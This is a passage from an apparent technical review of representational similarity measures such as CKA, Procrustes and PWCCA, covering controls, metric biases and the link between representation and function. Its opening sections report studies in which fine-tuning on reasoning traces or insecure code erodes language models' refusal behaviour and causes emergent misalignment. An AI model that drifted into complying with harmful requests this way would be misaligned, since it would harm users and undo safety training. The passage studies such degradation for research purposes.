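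CKA also misses any shift that all harmful prompts share, such as a common move from refusal toward compliance. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured movement along the line from the average activation for a compliant answer to the average for a refusal, which is possible only because the model's units correspond before and after training. In the 7B model, activations moved away from refusal at every peak layer, with an average shift of −7.08. In the 3B model, which has the higher ratio, the direction varied from layer to layer and the average shift was close to zero (−0.013). The two measures therefore agree better in the 7B model. They don't establish whether the layers with the highest ratio are also the ones that matter for safety.

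### Training on neutral data as a control

Comparing two prompt sets doesn't show what the model would have done after other training of the same length. To find that out, the experimenter needs to train a second copy of the original model as a control, using neutral data and the same number of steps and learning rate. The optimizer, batch size, text length and number of trainable weights should match too.

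Many experimenters fine-tune only a small set of added weights and choose its size through a setting called the rank. In *SliceFine* (2025), raising the rank lowered the upper layers' CKA with the original model on two tasks, judging sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On two paraphrase tasks, CKA stayed high at every rank.

The experimenter should compare the treated model and the control with each other as well as with the original. If both have a CKA of 0.85 with the original, they may have changed in the same way or in different ways. With several runs of each, the experimenter can directly use the effect E from the section on baselines. Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed for the fine-tuning runs in their main experiment, so those runs can't show how much the results vary between runs.

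The control also helps check the harmful-to-harmless ratio. If the ratio at layer 23 were also near 2 after neutral training, the peak would be due to the prompts and not the reasoning data. Dividing the treated model's ratio by the control's removes most of the bias from unequal chance levels and unequal room to change, because both ratios use the same prompts and original activations.

Zhu and colleagues trained another model that comes close to such a control. They fine-tuned the 3B model on 10,000 step-by-step math solutions from a different collection, with the same learning rate and number of passes. It fulfilled 12.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 20.3% for the main version. Measuring the ratio in this model would show how much of the 2.27 is associated with the loss of safety. But the solutions contained no thinking traces and came from different problems, so the comparison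 couldn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the problems.

A good neutral data set differs from the treatment data only in the property under study. For example, Betley and colleagues found that training on code with hidden security flaws can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general. In their control, the code was the same, but the user said it was for teaching. Models trained on that version did not become misaligned.

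*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) followed the effect through the layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giordani compared the pretrained model, the version trained to follow instructions safely, and that safe version after further training on the insecure code. At each layer, he took the average change in activations from the pretrained model to the safe version as a direction, then projected all three models' activations onto it. The insecure-code model stayed close to the safe version in the early layers but drifted back toward the pretrained model in deeper ones. Giordani reads this as erosion of the earlier safety training. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teaching version, so it can't show whether any training on such code would have caused the same drift.

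Two runs with the same number of training steps can still move the weights by different amounts. A model that already predicts the neutral data well gets small gradients from it, so under plain gradient descent its weights barely change. Adam removes much of that difference by rescaling the gradients. Reporting how far the weights moved in both runs lets readers judge whether the control was a fair comparison.

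### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Several recent studies compare models before and after training to test whether RL changes a model less than other training does. *PRISM* (2026) compares three language models in their original form, after mid-training (further training between pretraining and the final stage), and after RL. Linear CKA between each model before and after RL was above 0.998 at every layer on encyclopedia articles, web text and math problems. Mid-training caused larger changes, at different layers in each model.

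These scores come from only 200 prompts per kind of text, so a high level of similarity by chance may have compressed part of the scale. The two stages also differ in more than the training algorithm, and mid-training may simply have trained the model more.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes a closer comparison of RL and supervised fine-tuning, starting both from the same model and using the same prompts. It measures change in the model's representations on unrelated Wikipedia text, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbors. The RL-trained model scored 0.94 for similarity to the original, and the supervised model scored 0.56. At equal performance on the new task, RL also preserved more of the model's earlier skills.

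They traced the difference in forgetting to how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original's, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting under both methods in a small image network, and 71% in the language models. RL keeps the distance small because the model trains on answers it already produces with some probability, whereas supervised training can use answers from any source.

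The image network made it possible to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many sets of labels were equally good. When Shenfeld and colleagues computed the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs and used them for supervised training, the network forgot less than it did under RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Comparing RL with ordinary supervised fine-tuning therefore changes both the algorithm and the training data. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an experimenter should include a supervised run on answers generated by the RL-trained model.

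## When the score misses a change or exaggerates one

Suppose a layer has two units, and four probe inputs produce the activation rows (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A change then sets the second unit's output to zero. The last two rows both become (0, 0), so the layer no longer distinguishes inputs 3 and 4. Linear CKA between the activations before and after the change is still 0.99995.

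The first unit has 100 times the variance of the second, and CKA squares the variances, which gives the first unit 10,000 times the influence. Let λᵢ be the variance of a layer's principal component i. If a change deletes some components and leaves the others alone, the formulas for the two measures reduce to

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√(Σ λᵢ over kept components / Σ λᵢ over all components)

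In a layer with one component of variance 100 and 99 components of variance 1, deleting the 99 small ones removes about half the variance and leaves a single direction. CKA between the original and reduced layers is 0.995, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.58 on its scale from 0 to 2. If the small components stay and the large one's pattern over the inputs turns by 10 degrees, CKA falls further, to 0.97. An experimenter ranking layers by CKA would conclude that the layer that lost 99 directions was more stable.

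### Deleted components and new seeds

Ding and colleagues tried such deletions on the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units. They removed principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They counted the loss as detected when a measure gave a distance greater than its average distance between two BERT models with different seeds. Before any deletion, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

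| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss until only about 23 components remained. PWCCA did best on this test but worst on the earlier test of whether a new seed outweighs a change of layer. Procrustes ranked between them on both tests.

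Both tests assume that a new seed changes nothing important. To avoid this assumption, Ding and colleagues also compared the measures with behavior. They collected representations that varied in some respect, used the most accurate one as the reference, and computed each representation's distance from it. They calculated the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy.

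| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed only | misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
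| ResNet-14: seed | corrupted photographs | 0.04 | 0.06 | not computed |

The third row comes closest to comparing one model with itself, because all 100 networks were fine-tuned copies of a single BERT. They differed only in the fine-tuning seed and performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. On misleading pairs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though the probe inputs were ordinary sentences. So some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in PWCCA reflected real differences in behavior.

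No measure did well when the pretraining seed also varied. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy varied less in those sets, or because two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

Comparing a model with itself removes part of the problem. If only the input changes, there is no variation between seeds and the computation is repeatable, so even a drop in CKA to 0.99995 is detectable. But CKA still understates the size of the loss. Procrustes takes little compute to add as a second measure and gives small components more weight, though in retraining experiments it is also more sensitive to variation between seeds. In the BERT test, it still failed to detect the loss of most components.

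### ReSi

The benchmark *ReSi* extends this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use networks that differ only in their random seed and compare the similarity of their representations with differences in their behavior, measured by accuracy in one test and by individual predictions in the other. A mismatch is hard to interpret, since two networks can give different answers because of their final classifiers rather than their representations.

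In the other four tests, the expected answer comes from the benchmark's design. Three of them retrain five networks per condition. The conditions differ in how many training labels are random, how strongly the training images or texts were altered, or how reliably an artificial clue in the input gives away the label. A measure passes if it rates networks from the same condition as more similar than networks from different conditions, which means comparing W₁ and W₂ with B. The last test checks whether the similarity between two layers of the same network falls as the distance between them grows.

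*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) lists the rank correlations with accuracy differences, each calculated from the 45 possible pairs of ten networks.

| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | not reported | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
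| Neighbor overlap | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.22 | 0.07 |

Even with 45 independent pairs, the standard error would be about 0.15. These pairs are not independent because they share networks, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. CKA correlated better with differences in individual predictions, with correlations of 0.48 for BERT and 0.52 for SmolLM2, a more recent language model.

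These correlations are far below the 0.9 that CKA reached on BERT when the layer varied. Layers of BERT differ greatly in how well a classifier can use them, whereas ten seeds of one network have nearly the same accuracy. A measure that separates layer 3 from layer 11 may therefore fail to rank small changes within layer 11, a harder task that most comparisons of a model with itself involve. The three retraining tests are a better guide to whether a measure can detect a changed factor, though no measure was best in every domain.

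Khandait and Gerken's remedy combines several layers of each network before comparing the networks. They turn each layer's table of similarities into a table of probabilities for a random walk among the inputs, multiply the tables, and compute CKA on the product. This raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 on the antonym task and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the numbers task. The best choice of layers depended on the test, and multiplying too many tables erases the differences between inputs. The larger drawback for a layer-by-layer comparison is that readers can't tell from one combined score where in the network a change occurred.

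### When a few inputs or directions decide the score

Some language models have layers with one dominant component. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), single activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B rise only to 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models with such spikes in the middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, whereas models without the spikes need hundreds.

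Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found the same concentration in very deep or wide image networks and traced it to a few inputs. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' first components, and the other components have almost no effect on the score. This is why long runs of consecutive layers in these networks scored close to 1 with each other.

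Most test images had small values on the first component, but some "dominant" images had values orders of magnitude larger. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Solid images of the matching color activated each network's layers even more strongly. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the runs of near-identical layers disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough.

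Keeping the weights fixed does not remove this fault. Blurring the probe images leaves the blue backgrounds blue, so CKA can stay high whatever happens to the other images. Shifting the colors instead can make CKA fall sharply because of a few images. In retraining experiments, the seed determines which images dominate, which lowers similarity both within and between conditions. Calculating the effect E subtracts out the average drop, but the extra variation makes small effects harder to detect. The factor being studied can also create or remove the dominance. For example, randomly changing the colors of training images made the blocks much weaker, so comparing networks trained with and without this step would partly measure how they treat plain backgrounds.

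One remedy is to find the dominant inputs in the reference condition, drop those rows from both matrices, and report CKA with and without them. The score without them should not replace the full score, because the experimenter has to choose how many inputs to drop and the network's response to those inputs is real.

In their study of corrupted text, Chan and colleagues instead removed columns from both matrices before computing CKA, dropping the five units with the highest variance on the clean text. In the example at the start of this section, removing the first unit would leave only zeros in the altered matrix, which would immediately expose the loss. This method requires the units in the two matrices to correspond, and the number five is arbitrary. It also misses a unit that becomes extreme only under the changed condition, because it ranks units on the clean text.

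### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far CKA can fall when part of a representation moves as a block. Start with a centered matrix X. Leave a fraction ρ of its rows where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered matrix approaches

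ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / mean ‖x‖² · √PR

Here m is the average of the rows that stayed, the mean is over the squared lengths of all rows, and PR is the participation ratio of X. The direction of movement does not affect the result. At large c, the altered layer's Gram matrix depends only on which inputs moved, so CKA measures how well the original layer separated those inputs from the others.

After centering, moving one row is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is √50/9,999, or about 0.0007, so moving one input far enough could take CKA from 1 to almost 0. If the movement is at right angles to the layer's other variation, halving CKA takes a move of about 50 times the typical length of a row. Activations like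 those in Qwen2.5-1.5B make such distances conceivable, but an ordinary layer would be very unlikely to produce them.

A large group of points can lower CKA by moving a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with the centers 1.1 side lengths apart, and moved one cube away from the other. CKA fell below 0.2, even though nothing changed within either cube and a flat boundary still separated them. The formula gives a limit of 0.11 as the distance grows. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance, but it did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median.

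They repeated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the representations in the last layer before the output, then moved one class's representations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly dropped to nearly 0, although the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time.

CKA measures relations such as the distances between groups, and those distances did change. Whether it exaggerated the change depends on what uses the layer's activations. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement, but otherwise it may change the output.

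Such shifts can still occur when a model is compared with itself. For example, fine-tuning on one topic could easily move all inputs on that topic together. But the shifts are easy to identify in this comparison, as long as units correspond. The experimenter can subtract the old activations from the new ones, see whether one group moved as a block, and multiply the shift by the next layer's weights to see whether that layer responds. These steps aren't possible between networks trained from scratch. In a network with skip connections, the shift can also affect later layers directly, so finding no response at the next layer isn't conclusive.

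Neighbor-based measures can correct this, and they also work after retraining. Islam and colleagues limit each input's row in the kernel table to its nearest neighbors and scale the row to a fixed total, so a lone outlier can't dominate. In their version of the two-cube test, CKA fell as the groups moved apart, while this measure settled at a constant, higher value. They also tested both measures on five concentric rings of points that merged one by one, a change that CKA missed. Only the neighbor-based measure ranked the stages correctly.

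However, these neighbor-based measures reveal little about how far apart the groups are. If training moved a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests farther apart, the score could stay the same. The experimenter also has to choose the number of neighbors. The new measure ranked the rings correctly at every number tried, while CKA limited to neighbors did so only at the lower ones.

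### Steering CKA while keeping the behavior

Another experiment by Davari and colleagues shows how loosely CKA can be related to accuracy. They took an image network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further on the sum of two losses. One penalized changes to the network's original outputs. The other penalized differences between the network's CKA map and a map they had chosen. A CKA map contains the CKA of every pair of layers.

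| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

Other targets were pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, and the resulting maps resembled them, with network accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. The researchers also made wide ResNet-34 networks produce nearly the same map as a thin one, changing accuracy by about half a percentage point. They plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all been made similar and found that part of one class had moved far from everything else. The optimization had produced the kind of shift the formula describes, although no term in the loss specified it.

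The experiment shows what can happen when the training objective rewards it, which ordinary training objectives do not. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA or earlier work based on it. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, and a controlled comparison of a model with itself mostly avoids that problem. The exception is a factor that acts on similarity directly, such as a training penalty for moving away from the original activations. CKA may then stay high because training optimized something close to it.

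They generally advise using several measures and stating what kind of similarity each one captures. This takes little computation but gives experimenters more scores to choose from, so they should fix the main measure in advance.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Davari and colleagues also compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with two others, one trained on random labels and one with random weights. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the filters in those layers looked completely different. This is probably because all three networks received the same images, and images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in almost any first layer.

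In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two networks by adding heavy random noise to every weight of a pretrained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a similarity score of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The comparison used only 20 images, so finite-sample bias may have contributed to both scores.

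Their correction, deconfounded CKA, removes the part of each layer's table that the inputs predict. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, and K that of the layer:

1. Find the number α that makes αK₀ as close as possible to K.
2. Subtract αK₀ from K, and do the same for the other layer with its own α.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the two remainders, since CKA needs valid kernels, and rescale them.
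4. Compute CKA between the results.

In the example, the score fell to 0.43 for the noise-filled networks and to 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned ones, which is the expected order.

Apart from step 3, this is the formula for a partial correlation. If s is the CKA between the two layers, and s₁ and s₂ are their CKAs with the raw inputs, all computed from centered tables, the corrected score is

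s′ = (s − s₁s₂) / √((1 − s₁²)(1 − s₂²))

If two layers each have a CKA of 0.9 with the pixels, that similarity alone would give them a CKA of 0.81 with each other. Correcting for it lowers a measured CKA of 0.90 between the layers to 0.47.

The formula also shows how far a comparison of a model with itself solves the problem. Suppose a layer follows the inputs equally closely in both conditions, so s₁ = s₂. Then

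1 − s = (1 − s₁²)(1 − s′)

If the part of the representation that doesn't come from the inputs is unchanged, s′ and s are both 1. Input similarity therefore can't create a false difference, but it makes real differences look smaller, especially in early layers. In an early layer with s₁ = 0.9, the drop in CKA is 0.19 times the drop in s′, while in a later layer with s₁ = 0.3 it is 0.91 times. The same change beyond the inputs would look almost five times larger in the later layer. Studies of retraining and further training often find that early layers barely change and later ones change a lot, and this effect could partly explain that pattern.

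Deconfounding helped most in the early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether pairs of ResNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, with ordinary CKA, none of the 50 trained pairs scored significantly higher than one kind of random network, and 28% scored significantly higher than another. With deconfounded CKA, all of them did. From the fifth block on, almost none did with either version.

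They also tested the correction by fine-tuning a multilingual language model on a sentence-similarity task in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian and comparing each version with the original. One would expect the model to change more for a language that differs more from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36, the opposite of the expected direction, and deconfounding changed it to 0.92. With an image model and four styles of picture, deconfounding raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.90. These results rest on only four languages and four styles, though each had ten runs. When they correlated similarity with accuracy on corrupted photographs, deconfounding raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

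The correction assumes that input similarity adds to a layer's table in proportion, which is less plausible in deep layers. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the pixel table helped in deep blocks but also removed what all earlier layers had contributed. When a layer follows the inputs very closely, little remains after the subtraction, and the division magnifies any noise in it.

When the input is the factor that changes, the raw inputs have a different similarity table in each condition, and subtracting both tables could remove part of the effect under study. A simpler check is to compute CKA between the original and altered inputs and plot it as layer zero. If raw recordings score 0.6 with their noisy versions, a first layer that also scores 0.6 has neither reduced nor amplified the difference. Text has no obvious raw table to use, because tokens are labels rather than measurements.

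### Categories that hide individual items

The choice of probe inputs can also hide a change in later layers, where a classifier has usually separated its categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 competition on comparing representations, argues that CKA then mostly measures agreement on the categories. Among its image models, those with the lowest capacity matched each other best. It attributes this to small models being unable to represent anything beyond the categories that any competent classifier learns. When the probe images showed only breeds of dog, the models' disagreement about individual images became visible.

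A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten equally common categories account for half of a layer's variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and differences within categories account for the other half, spread over 100 directions. Two layers agree perfectly on the category averages and not at all on anything within a category. With unlimited inputs, their CKA is

(0.5²/9) / (0.5²/9 + 0.5²/100) = 0.92

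The categories dominate because their variance is concentrated in a few directions. The size of this effect varies. Kornblith and colleagues' within-class scores, described earlier, showed that the similarity between their networks extended to individual images.

Comparing a model with itself does not remove this fault. If noise blurs the differences between individual dogs but leaves dogs far from cars, CKA stays high because the categories are separated in both conditions. Similarly, if a model strongly separates harmful from harmless prompts, CKA on a mixture of the two would mainly show whether that separation survived. The study of reasoning training avoided this by scoring the two sets of prompts separately.

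The natural remedy is to compute CKA within each category and average the results. This requires labels, and each category has fewer inputs than the full set, which raises chance similarity unless the experimenter uses debiased CKA. The average also hides any change in how far apart the categories are, so it is best reported alongside the overall score.

### Symmetric sets of inputs

Some sets of inputs stay the same after a transformation. If the probe images show one object at every angle, turning all of them by 30 degrees gives the same set. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that equally good representations of such a set can score as different.

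Their simplest example has four units that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, with negative values replaced by zero. The stimuli are right, up, left and down. If the preferred directions are the same four, each stimulus activates one unit, and the four responses are at right angles to one another. If the preferred directions are 45 degrees off, each stimulus activates two units equally. Neighboring stimuli then share one active unit, and their responses have a dot product of 0.5.

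CKA between these two arrangements is 0.82, even though a linear readout can recover the direction exactly from either one. In both, unit 1 minus unit 3 gives one coordinate of the stimulus and unit 2 minus unit 4 gives the other. CKA is below 1 because no rotation of the four-unit space turns one set of responses into the other.

The effect weakens as the number of units grows. If the width of each unit's response stays the same, the similarity between two stimuli can vary by at most (2/n)·tan(π/n) as the preferred directions turn, where n is the number of units and a multiple of 4. This limit is 0.5 for four units and 0.025 for 16. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that training can reduce the effective number of units. In a network with 15 hidden units, noisy gradient descent aligned the units along only four directions. A penalty on activity similarly silenced all but four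 units.

They then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' arrangements were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error was unrelated to the arrangement.

What this means for a comparison of a model with itself depends on the design:

- After retraining, each seed settles on its own arrangement. This lowers similarity within and between conditions alike, so the effect E largely removes it, provided the factor doesn't influence which arrangements occur.
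- During further training, the arrangement can drift. In the small networks, the similarities between stimuli kept changing as training continued, without settling on one pattern. A control model trained equally long on neutral data would show how much of a drop in CKA is drift.
- With fixed weights, the arrangement can't change, so the problem arises only if the altered input is itself a symmetry of the set, such as turning every image by the same angle. CKA then falls unless the layer's responses to the turned images are a rotation of its responses to the originals. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth saw CKA vary with the angle in three standard image models, but object recognition doesn't treat all angles alike, so the change may matter to those models.

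Deconfounded CKA can't generally remove this effect, because the arrangement comes from the network, not from similarities among the inputs. To correct for it, the experimenter has to know what the symmetry is. For rotated copies of one image, the experimenter could shift the rows of one matrix through all the angles and keep the highest score, but would then need to run the same search for the shuffled comparisons. For ordinary photographs or text, nobody has a full list of the symmetries.

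## What a change in representation says about function

If a layer's CKA with the reference condition falls from 1 to 0.7, the pattern of similarities between inputs in that layer has changed, but the network's outputs may be exactly the same. This can happen even in a network with only two sets of weights.

### The same outputs from a different geometry

A two-layer network with no nonlinear functions multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h = W₁x, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Ah but leaves every output the same, which is why Raghu and colleagues argue for ignoring invertible linear maps when comparing representations. CKA doesn't ignore these maps, so its score can be low even when the network's function hasn't changed.

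In the two-unit example, let W₁ and W₂ be identity matrices and let A shrink the second unit to a tenth of its size. CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.71, but the outputs are identical because W₂A⁻¹ multiplies the second unit by 10. CKA can drop further in wider layers. If a layer varies equally along p directions, CKA approaches 1/√p as A stretches one of them more and more. For 100 directions, that limit is 0.1.

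It is even easier to change a network's function without changing its hidden representation. If W₁ stays the same and W₂ changes, the hidden layer is identical by every measure, but the outputs can be completely different.

Compensating changes in the weights are mainly a problem when the network is retrained or trained further. When only the input changes, the output changes by W₂ times the change in h, which is zero only if the change in h lies in the null space of W₂.

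In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of W₁ and W₂ that minimizes the squared error on a given training set. The hidden layer can carry the input directions that the task needs in almost any arrangement. It can also carry directions that are useless for the task, as long as W₂ can cancel them. To show how much freedom this leaves, the researchers chose an optimal network for a small task about a hierarchy of items, with hidden activations that formed the shape of an elephant.

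In another experiment, the networks' weights moved at random among the optimal solutions. RSA scores between networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working. The same could happen during further training, so a model may still compute the same function even when a classifier trained on its original activations fails on its new ones.

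### Noise in the weights narrows the choice

Braun and colleagues then asked what might favor some of these solutions over others. Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new data narrows the choice of geometry, because both depend only on the product of the two matrices, W₂W₁, in which A cancels. For example, if every input number carries independent noise of variance σ², the expected error rises by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

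Noise in the weights does. The hidden activations multiply any noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to

Σ‖W₁x‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where the sum runs over the training inputs. In the two-unit example, let A multiply one unit by a. That unit then contributes 2a² + 1/a², which is 3 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 0.1. The minimum is at a = 0.84 for either unit, so in the most robust network both units are equally strong, and its CKA with the original is 1. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither term. In general, the solutions most robust to weight noise all share one table of similarities between inputs, and the training data determine that table.

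The solutions with the smallest total weights also share a single table, but it can differ from the first one unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Weight decay favors small weights, so it should reduce the freedom in practice. For the same reason, varying the strength of weight decay could change CKA even though the networks compute the same function. The analysis describes which solutions exist and makes no assumption about how training reaches them.

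### Nonlinear networks

The rectifier in the toy network from the first section allows a similar change. If unit 1's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is reduced from 2 to 0.2, its activations become ten times larger, but the network's output stays the same for every input. CKA between the two versions is 0.49 on the three probe inputs. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies would also leave the output unchanged, as would adding a unit with no outgoing weight.

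Braun and colleagues made such changes to image classifiers with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They could alter the hidden layer's similarity table substantially without changing the function. When they required only that the predicted labels on the training set stay the same, they could arrange the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. When they added noise to the weights, networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units lost accuracy sooner than the originals, as the linear theory suggests.

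*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of function-preserving changes amounts to adding, duplicating and rescaling the responses of units. Each unit adds a term to the table of dot products between inputs, so the table splits into an essential part, from responses the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from responses that cancel out or that the output ignores.

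A wider hidden layer can have more auxiliary responses. For rectifier networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores compatible with one function grows with width until it reaches limits that no longer depend on the function. Their score is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two tables. If no probe input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), this correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference table. For 100 probe inputs, 4,949 units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function are enough. CKA can't be negative, so these limits don't apply to it directly, but rescaling units changes CKA too, as the toy network shows.

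A preference for small weights again narrows the range of possible representations. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have length u and its outgoing weights have length v. Rescaling the unit leaves the product uv fixed, and u² + v² is smallest when u = v, which makes u² equal to uv. The unit's term in the similarity table is proportional to u², so each response then counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. If a linear independence condition holds, all rectifier networks that compute a given function with the smallest weights have the same similarity table, whatever their width.

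Both studies prove that very different networks can have the same function, but these proofs don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. Training did produce very different geometries in one small case, when Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit rectifier networks on XOR, a task where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. From random starting weights, gradient descent reached two families of solutions whose similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated. However, the two families gave the same answers only on the task and computed different functions elsewhere. Theiss and colleagues also don't claim to have found every change that preserves a network's function.

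### Properties that take up little variance

Lampinen and colleagues describe a mismatch between representation and function that ordinary training produces. They review experiments in which a small network learned to compute two properties of a string of binary digits, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, and it read both from its last hidden layer with a linear classifier. But the linear property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

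CKA magnifies this difference because it squares the variances. Suppose each property occupies a single direction, and the rest of the variance is spread over so many directions that it barely affects CKA. If a change of condition erases either property, the network loses one of its two tasks, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.995 when the hard property is erased and to about 0.10 when the easy one is.

The gap in variance arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and what they learn first takes up more variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard property before the easy one. A second cause is that a network can compute a property like XOR in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. A wide layer may mix them, which spreads the variance over many dissimilar directions. Similar biases appeared in Transformers and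 convolutional networks, and they generally persisted with other optimizers and with weight decay.

These results are compatible with the finding that each response counts in proportion to its contribution when weights are as small as possible. That finding is about single units' responses, and a network may need many units to compute one nonlinear property.

The bias can reverse the order of similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare groups of five networks. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to those trained on the easy one alone, and very different from those trained on the hard one alone. In another comparison, networks trained only on hard properties were less similar to others trained on the same properties than to networks trained on easy ones.

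A skill that a model learns during further training may take up little variance because the model learned it late. A CKA near 1 between the model before and after that training is therefore weak evidence that it learned nothing. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments trained small networks from scratch.

Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, is a poor remedy because directions that don't affect the outputs would dominate the score. The network in the example has two outputs, so at most two directions of its last hidden layer affect them. If the experimenter knows which property matters, it is better to measure it directly, for instance by tracking the difference between the average activations for inputs with and without it. This doesn't help with properties that nobody thought to look for.

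### Where fine-tuned models change and which parts matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Sen and colleagues compared which parts of a language model change during fine-tuning with which parts are causally important. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two data sets per task.

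They mainly measured change in two ways, neither of which was a similarity score of the kind this method uses. The first was the KL divergence between each layer's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The second applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer and scored the resulting answers. By this measure, fine-tuning mostly affected the later layers. An appendix adds CKA between the original and fine-tuned models, computed on individual tokens, and the largest changes were again late, in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

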